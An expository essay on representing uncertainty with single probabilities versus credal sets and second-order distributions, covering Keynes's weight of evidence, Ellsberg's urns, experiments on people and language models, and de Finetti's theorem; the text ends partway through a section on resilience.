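# Can a single probability represent what an AI system does not know?

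## What one number says and what it leaves out

People and machines often express uncertainty as a probability, a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Weather services and bookmakers do this, and so will a language model (an AI system that answers questions in text) if a user asks how sure it is. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have argued for about a century over how much such a number can represent. An agent (a person or system that holds beliefs and makes choices) that says "50 percent" may have good evidence that the chances are even, or it may have chosen the midpoint because it has no evidence either way. Some theorists hold that one probability, or one consistent system of probabilities, is enough for both cases. Others want something richer, such as a probability distribution over probabilities (a second-order distribution), a set of probability assignments (a credal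 set), or a measure that can give weight to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them (a belief function).

### Credence, expected value and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is three times as likely as no rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.75 in rain. A sharp credence is a single exact number.

A probability function assigns a number to every event in a collection, including combinations of events, and obeys a few axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) lists the usual ones: a certain event gets 1, an impossible event gets 0, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability of either happening is the sum of their probabilities. A probability function also determines how an agent should learn. After learning E, the agent's new probability for X should be the old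 probability of "X and E" divided by the old probability of E. If the probability of rain is 0.75 and the probability of rain and wind together is 0.6, then someone who learns that it is raining should give wind a probability of 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

According to the orthodox theory of choice, a person should choose the option with the highest expected value, calculated from their credences. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For someone with credence 0.75 in rain, a ticket that pays $10 if it rains has an expected value of $7.50.

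Calibration is a property of a long record of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities she uses. For language models, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, use the word for agreement between a model's estimated uncertainty and how often its answers are correct. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) lists several studies that found good calibration, in various settings, in models that had received only their initial training on text.

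### Three tennis matches

The best-known illustration of what a single probability can hide comes from *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin, 1988; first printed in 1982). In it, Miss Julie can bet on three tennis matches. In match A, she knows that the two players are about equally good, and she expects a close contest. In match B, she has never heard of either player. In match C, she has heard that one player is far better than the other, but she has no idea which.

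In match A, her credence that the player who serves first will win is 0.5, because she knows the players are level. In match B it is also 0.5, or at least she has no reason to favour either player. In match C it is 0.5 again, because for all she knows the stronger player is as likely to serve first as second.

A ticket that pays $10 if the first server wins therefore has an expected value of $5 in every match. Gärdenfors and Sahlin use the example against what they call strict Bayesianism, the doctrine that one probability measure represents everything a decision maker knows about the situation and that she should then maximise expected utility. Under this doctrine Julie has to treat the three tickets alike, but they think she could reasonably treat them differently.

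The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* plots a curve for each of the three matches. The curve shows how reliable each possible value for the first server's chance of winning is, given what Julie knows. The curve for match A has a sharp peak at 0.5, and the curve for match B is flat. The curve for match C is a U, high near 0 and 1 and low in the middle, because Julie knows only that the match will be lopsided. Her credence is 0.5 in both match A and match C, even though 0.5 is the best-supported chance in match A and the worst-supported in match C.

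A good forecasting record would not expose the difference. Suppose Julie forecasts a thousand matches of each kind, and a coin toss decides who serves first. She gives the first server a 0.5 chance of winning every time, and about half of the first servers win in all three groups. Her calibration is excellent even for the thousand matches she knew nothing about. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* makes the corresponding point mathematically for language models. A calibrated model's prediction error still has two parts, one that nothing in the text could remove and one that comes from information in the text that the model failed to use. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, recalls Foster's 1998 result that a forecaster can achieve calibration even on a sequence of events that an adversary has chosen.

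### Balance and weight

The economist John Maynard Keynes described the missing quantity sixty years before Julie. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) distinguishes the balance of evidence for and against a claim, which fixes its probability, from the amount of evidence, which he called weight. New evidence may raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". Speaking loosely, he compared probability to the difference between the favourable and the unfavourable evidence, and weight to their sum.

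In Julie's case, the evidence is evenly balanced in all three matches, but its weight differs. It has the least weight in match B. It has more in matches A and C, though it is hard to say which of the two has more. Keynes thought that people can compare weights only in a restricted class of cases, the clearest being when two bodies of evidence concern the same claim and one contains the other and adds to it. Julie's knowledge of match A does not contain her knowledge of match C, or the reverse.

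Evidence can gain weight without pinning down the chance more narrowly. Suppose a friend truthfully tells Julie that the two strangers in match B are badly mismatched, which makes it a match of type C. She knows more, so the weight has gone up, but her credence is still 0.5. The chances she has to take seriously used to cover the whole range evenly. Now they lie further apart, near 0 and 1. Keynes made the same observation about the statistician's "probable error", a measure of spread that usually, but not always, shrinks as evidence comes in.

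A probability of 0.5 can come from too little evidence, as in match B, or from conflicting evidence. If two equally trustworthy coaches give Julie opposite tips, her probability returns to 0.5 even though she has a good deal of evidence.

Keynes was unsure how much weight mattered. He denied that a probability with more weight is more likely to be correct. Given what Julie knows, 0.5 is the right figure each time. He found it plausible that someone deciding what to do should consider weight as well as probability, but admitted that he could hardly think of a clear example.

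### First-order and second-order uncertainty

Uncertainty itself can also be divided into two kinds. First-order uncertainty, usually called "aleatoric" (from the Latin for dice), is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows the probabilities. Second-order uncertainty, usually called "epistemic" (from the Greek for knowledge), is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), the field's standard introduction, gives the example of a weather forecaster who is quite certain that the chance of rain is 50 percent, and who on another day puts the chance at 20 percent but has too little data to trust the figure.

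Researchers often put numbers on the split. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no event is 1 bit at an even chance and 0 at certainty, and they use the identity

H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

where Y is the outcome and θ is the unknown chance. The term E[H(Y | θ)] is the entropy that would remain, on average, if someone revealed θ. The term I(Y; θ), the mutual information, is what the revelation would remove. To apply the formula to Julie, assume that the chance in match A is exactly 0.5, that in match B every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and that in match C the stronger player wins nine times in ten. The total is then 1 bit in every match. In match A all of it is first-order. In match B the split is 0.72 bits first-order to 0.28 second-order, and in match C it is 0.47 to 0.53.

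By this measure, Julie has more second-order uncertainty about match C than about match B, although she knows more about match C. Researchers disagree about whether to accept that result. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, examine the extreme case, in which the chance is either 0 or 1 and the learner cannot tell which. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining candidates differ call this the maximum possible, while those who measure it by the number of candidates put it close to zero, since only two remain.

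Another problem is that epistemic uncertainty is popularly defined as the part that more data would remove, and Young proves that this definition and the mutual-information measure cannot both be right. In the proof's main example, a learner sees any number of cases from one setting, where the labels are fair coin flips. It then has to predict a label in another setting, where a hidden bit fixes the answer. More cases from the first setting give no information about the bit, while a single case from the second reveals it. The measure counts all of the uncertainty as epistemic, and the definition counts none of it. Match C is much the same, since Julie could watch other players for years without learning anything useful about the match, then learn nearly everything from watching these two play for a few minutes.

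Researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" even less consistently for language models. Suppose a model, asked ten times for the birthday of an obscure chemist, gives ten different dates. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, would call that spread aleatoric because it lies within one model's answers. They reserve "epistemic" for disagreement between models. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, would call the same spread epistemic because the model does not know the date. They use "aleatoric" for variety that comes from the task, such as when an ambiguous question has several right answers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) classifies wrong answers by how confidently the model states them. It calls a confident mistake "epistemic" and a hedged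 one "aleatoric", even when the model hedges by admitting its ignorance, whereas other researchers reserve "aleatoric" for chance, as in a dice roll.

Part of the disagreement is about words. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes this part to researchers using only two terms for many distinct quantities. Part of the disagreement is also substantive, because whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on what one holds fixed. A coin toss is the textbook case of pure chance, but as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the toss better than chance. Similarly, uncertainty that looks irreducible given what a user has typed to a chatbot becomes reducible once the chatbot can ask a question. The two kinds are also hard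 to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments on image classifiers and similar systems in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, which means they were nearly the same estimate. The plain definitions of first-order and second-order uncertainty still work, provided one says which probabilities are in question and what the agent can find out.

### Three questions

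Julie's predicament raises three questions that are easy to run together:

1. Is one number for one event enough?
2. Is one probability function over many events enough?
3. What should an agent report to the people who rely on it?

If the number is meant to show what Julie knows, the tennis matches settle the question about single numbers, and the answer is no. It does not follow that she needs anything beyond ordinary probability. A probability function covers combinations of events, and there the three matches come apart. Call the first server Anna, and suppose that the same two players will meet again next week under the same conditions. With the same assumptions as before, Julie's credences are these:

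| Match | Anna wins the first meeting | Anna wins both | Anna wins the second, given that she won the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

One result leaves Julie's opinion of match A unchanged, shifts her opinion of match B, and nearly settles match C. Defenders of sharp credences call this a difference in resilience, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is their standard reply to the argument from weight. They say the difference between good evidence and none shows up in the conditional probabilities, which determine how far the credence would move if the agent learned something new. Someone can therefore agree that 0.5 alone leaves out too much and still maintain that a single probability function, which includes those conditional probabilities, is complete.

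That person and the critics still disagree on two points. The first is whether the 0.67 for match B is justified. It comes from treating every possible chance as equally likely, and Julie has no more evidence for that than for anything else about the match. Other even-handed assumptions would give any figure from 0.5 up to 1. A defender will answer that she has to start somewhere, and a critic will reply that her evidence gives her no reason to choose one starting point over another. The second is whether Julie needs a reason to prefer a bet on match A to a bet on match B. If she bets on one meeting only, the 0.5 is the only figure in the table that affects the expected value of her ticket. The probability function records that she knows more about match A, but it gives her no reason to prefer betting on it.

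However that dispute is settled, an agent still has to choose what to report. Even an agent with a perfectly good probability function cannot report all of it, since a function over just ten yes-or-no events can take 1,023 numbers to write down. What is worth reporting depends on the recipient. Kirchhof and colleagues think a well-calibrated number is best for another program, which can compare it with a threshold and decide whether to use the answer. For a human reader, they favour a few sentences on which possibilities remain, why the system cannot decide between them, and what would help. For match C, the system might write, "One of these players is much stronger, I don't know which, and the result of any earlier meeting would probably tell you." A friend of Julie's could do more with that than with "50 percent". But such a description is harder to check than a number, and Kirchhof and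 colleagues warn that a model might list possibilities because similar lists were common in its training data, whether or not the list matches the model's own state.

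## Ellsberg's urns: preferences that no single probability explains

The tennis example does not settle whether Julie may prefer a bet on match A, which she knows more about, to a bet on match B at the same price. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described bets where many people prefer the one they know more about, and where no assignment of probabilities can account for that preference. His paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, used the word "ambiguity" for situations in which the probabilities are unknown or only partly known.

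### The three-colour urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. The bettor chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". The bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red ball (30) | Black ball (0 to 60) | Yellow ball (0 to 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
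| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People usually choose to bet on red over black, and on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". They can give the same reason for both choices, which is that they know how many balls win. Exactly 30 balls win the bet on red and exactly 60 win the bet on "black or yellow", but anywhere from 0 to 60 might win the bet on black, and anywhere from 30 to 90 might win the bet on "red or yellow".

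Now suppose that the bettor has a probability function P and maximises expected value. If she prefers red to black, then

P(red) > P(black).

If she prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", then

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red). Red would have to be both more and less probable than black, so no probability function fits.

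Neither the size of the prize nor her attitude to risk matters, because every bet ends in the same prize or in nothing. But the argument works only if her preferences are strict. Someone who gives black a probability of exactly 1/3 is indifferent between the two bets in each pair, and she could make the usual choices by breaking ties in favour of the known odds. This possibility matters for several of the experiments below.

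Ellsberg also described a pair of urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single probability function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give red and black in the unknown urn probabilities below 0.5 each, and the two must add up to 1. Keynes had compared the same two urns forty years earlier to illustrate the weight of evidence, and he thought the probability of drawing either colour was 1/2 in both.

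The appeal to conditional probabilities does not help defend sharp credences here, because the usual choices conflict with every probability function, whatever its conditional probabilities.

### The sure-thing principle

The "Savage axioms" of Ellsberg's title are seven conditions on preferences from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey all seven chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single probability function. Anyone who makes the usual choices must therefore break an axiom, and they break the second, the sure-thing principle. It requires that if two options pay the same amount in some event, that amount should not affect the choice between them.

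In the urn, that event is drawing a yellow ball, when the bets on red and on black both pay $0. If both payments rise to $100, the bets become "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Someone who prefers red to black should therefore prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

Savage introduced the principle with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy. Savage wrote that he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance". Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that the story fits the axiom poorly, because the businessman compares two options and the axiom compares four. They use a horse race instead. A bettor who prefers a ticket on horse A to a ticket on horse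 B should also prefer a ticket that wins on A or C to one that wins on B or C, because both of the new tickets win if C does.

Savage meant the axioms as standards for choosing well, and he compared them to logic. He thought that someone who accepts them and then finds that her preferences violate them should change her preferences. He did this himself after finding that his first answers to a related puzzle, by the economist Maurice Allais, violated them.

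Someone who makes the usual choices can object that the payment on yellow is relevant, because it changes what she knows about her chances. Adding yellow to the bet on black turns unknown odds into known ones, since black and yellow together make 60 balls. Adding yellow to the bet on red does the reverse. Pawitan and Lee recount that the people who broke the principle when Ellsberg tried the bets on them included the decision theorist Howard Raiffa and Savage himself.

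### The worst-case rule

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theory that allows the usual choices. Their agent has a credal set instead of a single probability function. For each option, she works out the expected value under every function in the set and takes the lowest. She then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest.

For the three-colour urn, every function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3. Black can have any probability b from 0 to 2/3, and yellow gets the rest, 2/3 − b. The four bets then come out like this:

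| Bet | Expected value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $100 × b | $0 (no black balls) | $66.67 |
| Red or yellow | $100 × (1 − b) | $33.33 (no yellow balls) | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Under this rule, the agent values the bet on red at $33.33 and the bet on black at $0, so it chooses red. It values "black or yellow" at $66.67 and "red or yellow" at $33.33, so it chooses "black or yellow". These are the usual choices, and the rule allows both without contradiction because the agent judges the bet on black as if the urn had no black balls, and the bet on "red or yellow" as if it had no yellow ones.

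Under the worst-case rule with the full range, the bet on black is worth nothing, so she would not pay a cent for it, though she would pay for a ticket with one chance in a thousand of winning. A much narrower range gives the same choices. If b runs only from 0.3 to 0.4, the lowest value is $30 for black and $60 for "red or yellow", still below the $33.33 for red and the $66.67 for "black or yellow". Any range with 1/3 strictly inside it gives the usual choices, so by themselves they reveal very little about how wide a person's range is. They also don't show that a person uses the worst-case rule, because other models can produce them. The smooth ambiguity model, for example, can do so by weighting the candidate probabilities instead of taking the worst.

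Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from axioms, as Savage had done. They weakened the axiom corresponding to the sure-thing principle and added one of their own: if an agent is indifferent between two options, she should like a coin toss between them at least as much as either one. The role of coin tosses is central to the dispute.

### Are the usual choices a mistake?

A good test of whether a choice is a mistake is whether people give it up once someone explains the error. Ellsberg reported that some thoughtful people, including Savage, wanted to keep their choices after thinking them over. This weakens the objection that the choices are simply mistakes, which would no more justify revising the theory of choice than wrong sums justify revising arithmetic. *A Quantum Cognition Analysis of the Ellsberg Paradox* (2011) also rejects this explanation and attributes the choices to a different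 kind of reasoning, guided by concepts as well as logic.

Another reply is that the choices come from a sensible habit applied where it doesn't fit. Outside laboratories, when we don't know the odds of a bet, the person offering it often does, so it is prudent to decline. Chen notes in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* that typical Ellsberg experiments share this feature, since somebody else knows what is in the urn. The habit may explain the usual choices, but it does not justify them if someone filled the urn before anyone picked a bet, because an urn with few black balls is bad for the bet on black but good for the bet on "red or yellow".

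Raiffa had felt the pull of the usual choices and concluded that he should resist it. His argument, published in 1961, uses a fair coin. Take the unknown urn with 100 red and black balls, and let the bettor choose her colour by tossing the coin, red for heads and black for tails. If a fraction r of the balls is red, her chance of winning is

½ × r + ½ × (1 − r) = ½,

whatever r is. She has turned the unknown urn into a known one at no cost, so she has no reason to pay extra for the urn with 50 balls of each colour.

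The coin also works on the three-colour urn. Suppose the bettor makes the usual choices, and Raiffa offers her two packages:

- **Known odds:** the bet on red if the coin lands heads, and the bet on "black or yellow" if it lands tails.
- **Unknown odds:** the bet on black if the coin lands heads, and the bet on "red or yellow" if it lands tails.

Whichever way the coin lands, she prefers the bet she gets from the known-odds package. Yet for every colour of ball, each package pays on exactly one side of the coin. Both packages therefore give her an even chance of $100, so she has no reason to prefer either.

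Someone who follows the worst-case rule can accept all of this arithmetic. She values each package at $50 and is indifferent between them. But she has to reject the step from "better if heads and better if tails" to "better". Savage's side sees that step as the sure-thing principle at its most compelling. Her side answers that the coin is valuable because it hedges, and that a hedge can be worth more than either of its parts. Her position becomes awkward once the coin has landed heads, because the hedge is gone and, if she applies the rule again, she values the bet on black that she now holds at $0.

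### What people do when the urn supplies the coin

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, ran an experiment in which draws from the urn replace Raiffa's coin. The known urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the unknown urn held 100 green and yellow balls. A participant could bet $10 on white, green or yellow. Using 49 white balls instead of 50 means that white can't even tie for the best bet, because under any single probability function at least one of green and yellow has a chance of at least 0.5.

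Before the bet, the experimenters drew a ball from the unknown urn, put it back, drew again, and showed the colours. Each participant had already written down which bet to place after each possible result (two greens, green then yellow, yellow then green, two yellows).

If a fraction g of the balls is green, then "green then yellow" and "yellow then green" both have probability g(1 − g). Someone who bets on green after one of these results and on yellow after the other will therefore win half the time when the colours differ, while someone who bets on white after both results will win 49 percent of the time. We can therefore know, without any opinion about g, that betting on white after both results is worse, unless all the balls are the same colour, in which case mixed results cannot happen.

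Even so, 18 of the 27 participants chose plans that another plan beats in this way. The most popular plan, chosen by 13 of them, was to bet on the colour that had come up twice, or on white after a mixed result. The standard models of ambiguity aversion cannot explain this, because they all assume monotonicity, which means that an agent never picks an option when another available option does better in every state of the world. An agent following the worst-case rule with a full range of probabilities would, for instance, bet on whatever colour came up first. That plan wins with probability g² + (1 − g)², which is never below one half.

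The other nine participants chose plans that fit some single probability function. Nobody chose a plan that requires ambiguity aversion and also obeys monotonicity. The 17 people who bet on white after both mixed results seem to have been doing the same thing as Ellsberg's bettors, since 15 of them said they would also have bet on white if there had been no draws.

The sample is small, and Kuzmics and colleagues put the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of such plans at 46 to 83 percent. The most common mistake also lowers the chance of winning by only 0.02 × g(1 − g), which is at most half a percentage point, or five cents on a $10 prize. Still, the result favours the view that people follow a simple habit of taking known odds when they feel ignorant over the view that they calculate the worst case. Kuzmics and colleagues cite earlier work by Yoram Halevy that points the same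 way. Halevy found that the people who avoid unknown urns are largely those who misjudge lotteries whose prizes are tickets to other lotteries, although a later study found a much weaker link.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much larger set of choices, from an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. Each asset paid out in one of three states. As with the urn, one state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities that summed to 2/3. The assets' prices changed from one choice to the next. The researchers scored how well each person's choices fit each theory on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 means that the choices fit the theory if the person is allowed to have wasted up to 10 percent of the budget.

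| Theory | Share of people scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| Part weight on the worst case, part on the best | 39.6% |
| One probability function, but not necessarily expected utility | 44.8% |
| Upper limit for all theories with several probability functions | 68.2% |

Sets of probabilities therefore have some room to improve on expected utility, but they aren't clearly better. The model that weights the worst and best cases fitted better for 42.9 percent of people, and expected utility with a single probability function fitted better for 44.8 percent. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was typically just above one half, the value at which the model becomes ordinary expected utility. Applying the worst-case rule to the full range would mean a weight of 1. A weight just above one half is equivalent to applying that rule to a narrow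 range around 1/3.

Dembo and colleagues also compared these choices with those from a version in which people knew all three probabilities. The scores for expected utility were very similar in the two versions. Much of the apparent failure of expected utility under ambiguity therefore also occurs without ambiguity. A single probability function is about right as a description of many people and wrong for many others. These findings weaken any argument that assumes ordinary good sense follows the worst-case rule, though they don't settle what a rational agent should do.

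### Language models at the urns

*Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* reports an early test on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 avoided the inconsistency in Allais's puzzle, where all the probabilities are known, but not the one in Ellsberg's. When the researchers gave it some high-level principles of rational choice, it avoided the inconsistency in Ellsberg's puzzle too.

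In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B on the pair of urns, running the same prompt 100 times on each model. The prompt described one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 balls in unknown proportion. It offered a choice of urn for a bet paying $20 on a red ball, then for the same bet on black. All four models chose the known urn for both colours in every run. Of the study's six questions about preferences, this was the only one on which all four models gave the typical human answer every time.

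Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested smaller open-weight models: Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, and Olmo 3 with 7 billion. A typical prompt offered a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball paid $30. The researchers varied the prize and shuffled the order of the options. Most of the models chose the urn with the known ratio nearly every time, an aversion to ambiguity that Tak and colleagues describe as far stronger than is typical in humans. In the surveys that Kuzmics and colleagues cite, slightly more than half of people avoid ambiguity. One version of Olmo 3 seemed neutral at first, but its choices mostly depended on the order of the options.

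A single probability could still explain these rates. Both prompts offered a choice between an even chance and an unknown one, with no option to answer "indifferent". A model with a sharp credence of 0.5 in red would be indifferent, and if it always broke ties towards the known urn, it would score 100 percent. In the sample prompt from Tak and colleagues, only red wins, so a single credence slightly below 0.5 would also explain the choice. Bini and colleagues asked about both colours, but they told the model to treat the two scenarios as completely separate. A model that took this literally could give red a probability below 0.5 in one scenario and black a probability below 0.5 in the other.

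In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) gave Ellsberg-style urns to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to measure how closely a model's choices track expected utility. The statistical method assumes that the model has one probability function, so Helzner warns that it has the wrong form for detecting ambiguity aversion.

### Representing ambiguity or repeating an answer

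Many textbooks describe Ellsberg's urns, usually along with what people choose. A language model could pick the known urn because it has learned that this is the answer people give.

Models can copy people in this way. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models were shown the abstracts of three scientific papers that describe loss aversion as a bias and estimate the weight of a loss relative to a gain at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The models then made their own choices about gambles, and they showed more loss aversion when the paper had reported more. The prompt told them to answer using only the information provided, which encourages copying. But in another experiment without that instruction, the models came to favour one of two equally valuable invented currencies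 after reading that people preferred it.

Copying cannot fully explain these choices, however. The large models that Bini and colleagues tested always chose the known urn, yet they never committed the gambler's fallacy or the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone), even though textbooks describe those human errors just as often. One possible explanation is that the fallacies lead to a plainly wrong answer, while a model gives up nothing by choosing the known urn. Qwen3 also differed from people when Tak and colleagues asked it to price objects. People usually demand more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it, and Qwen3 did the opposite.

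A better test would make the known urn cost something, and would vary how much the model knows about the other one. Suppose one box contains 100 balls, k of them red, and a second box contains 100 balls about which the model receives more or less information. The experimenter lowers k until the model switches to the second box. An agent with a sharp credence of 0.5 and an agent who follows the worst-case rule should switch at very different points:

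| Information about the second box | Sharp credence of 0.5: switches below | Worst-case rule: switches below |
|---|---|---|
| Between 45 and 55 red balls | k = 50 | k = 45 |
| Between 30 and 70 red balls | k = 50 | k = 30 |
| No information | k = 50 | never switches |

The experimenter would repeat every choice with black as the winning colour and state that the boxes stay the same, so that suspicion about one colour could not explain the results. It would also help to disguise the problem, for example by replacing the coloured balls with batches of machine parts. A model that merely repeats the textbook answer would not be expected to switch at a point that depends on the width of the range. The experimenter could also borrow from Yechiam and Tarabeih and tell the model, falsely, that most people prefer the second box. If that reverses its choices, it was probably imitating what most people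 choose.

Even a model that passed these tests would have shown only that it can use a range it was given, because the prompt always states what the bettor does not know. When the model itself lacks a fact, such as the birthday of an obscure chemist, the prompt does not point this out. An experimenter could test how a model handles this kind of ignorance by offering it two choices. The first is between a lottery with a 49 percent chance of winning and a bet that the chemist was born on an odd-numbered day of the month. The second is between the same lottery and a bet on an even-numbered day. A model that strictly preferred the lottery both times would have made Ellsberg's choices about its own knowledge, because no single probability function puts both odd and even below 49 percent. As a control, the experimenter could replace the birthday bets with bets on whether a fair die lands odd or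 even, and the same model should then turn the lottery down.

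## Probabilities about probabilities

Ellsberg's bettors don't know how many black balls are in the urn, but they can assign a probability to each possible number. One bettor might consider all 61 numbers equally likely, while another considers 30 more likely than 0 or 60. Either assignment is a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over candidate probability functions. It uses only ordinary probability, applied first to the draw and then to the odds of the draw. Theorists disagree about whether the extra layer adds anything.

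### Two coins

Suppose a bettor has two coins, one tested and one untested. A stranger gave her the untested coin, and she treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She began with the same opinion of the tested coin, but has since tossed it 98 times and seen 49 heads.

Statisticians often describe such opinions with Beta distributions. Under Beta(a, b), the density at a chance θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1), and the mean, a / (a + b), is the bettor's credence in heads on the next toss. After each toss, she adds 1 to a for heads or 1 to b for tails. Her opinion of the untested coin is Beta(1, 1), which is flat, and her opinion of the tested coin is Beta(50, 50), which has about 95 percent of its weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

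| | Untested coin, Beta(1, 1) | Tested coin, Beta(50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the next toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads, after seeing one head | 2/3 | 51/101, about 0.505 |
| Heads, after seeing four heads in a row | 5/6 | 54/104, about 0.519 |
| Two heads in a row | 1/3 | about 0.2525 |
| Ten heads in a row | 1/11 | about 1/680 |

The probability of two heads is the probability of one head multiplied by the probability of another after it, so it is 1/2 × 2/3 for the untested coin and 1/2 × 51/101 for the tested one. It also equals the mean of θ², which is the square of the mean plus the variance:

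P(two heads) = 0.25 + variance of θ.

The variance is 1/12 for the untested coin and about 0.0025 for the tested one. We can therefore use the bettor's credence in two heads to work out how spread out her opinion of the chance is, without asking her about chances. Her credences in three heads, four heads and so on determine the rest of the distribution's shape.

As with the tennis matches, the probability for one toss does not reflect the difference, but a single ordinary probability function over several tosses does. The difference also affects some of her bets. A ticket that pays $100 for two heads has an expected value of $33.33 with the untested coin and $25.25 with the tested one, so someone who maximises expected value will prefer to bet on the coin she knows less about.

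### De Finetti's theorem

The calculation started from a second-order distribution and worked out credences about tosses. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that one can also go the other way. Suppose someone has credences about an endless series of tosses, and the order of the results makes no difference to them. She thinks heads-heads-tails exactly as likely as tails-heads-heads, and likewise for longer sequences. Such credences are called exchangeable. De Finetti proved that they always have the form

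P(a particular sequence with h heads in n tosses) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) dF(θ),

where F is a probability distribution over numbers θ from 0 to 1. In words, she expects the same things as someone who believes that the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads, and who has a second-order distribution F over that chance. *de Finetti Style Theorems With Applications to Network Analysis* (2021) dates the first publication to 1931.

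De Finetti's result lets us read the second-order distribution F as a compact way to write down the bettor's opinions about tosses. She needs no separate opinions about the coin's "true probability". Savage (1972) argued in *Foundations of Statistics* that de Finetti had explained the case of a coin with an unknown probability of heads using personal probability (credence) alone. He was responding to theorists who thought the case required two kinds of probability, one for the coin and one for our beliefs about it.

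However, the theorem fails for finite sequences, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem*. If a bag holds one red and one black ball and you draw both, red-black and black-red are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, but two reds are impossible. No second-order distribution with mean 0.5 can give that result, because each makes the probability of two reds at least 0.25.

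In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, the philosopher Schwarz doubts that rational credences should always have the symmetry the theorem assumes, which is called exchangeability. Suppose a machine tosses the coin, and the bettor suspects that it alternates between heads and tails. After heads, tails, heads, tails, heads, she should think tails more likely on the next toss. If her credences were exchangeable, only the count of three heads and two tails would matter, and starting from Beta(1, 1) she would give heads a probability of 4/7. An ordinary probability function over sequences can express her suspicion, but a second-order distribution over one fixed chance cannot.

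### Resilience and the A_p distribution

The tested coin's 0.5 is more stable than the untested coin's. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this stability resiliency, or resilience, and *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity* (Skyrms, 1977) proposed a measure of it. Roughly, the measure is 1 minus the largest change in the credence that could come from learning any combination of statements on a given list. If the list contains only the result of one earlier toss, the credence in heads has a resilience of about 0.83 for the untested coin and 0.995 for the tested one.

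Skyrms applied resilience to Karl Popper's paradox of ideal evidence. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.5, and then sees a million tosses with heads half the time, still gives it 0.5. The tosses were therefore irrelevant by the usual test, which is whether evidence changes a probability. But they made the 0.5 more resilient, so further evidence would change it less.

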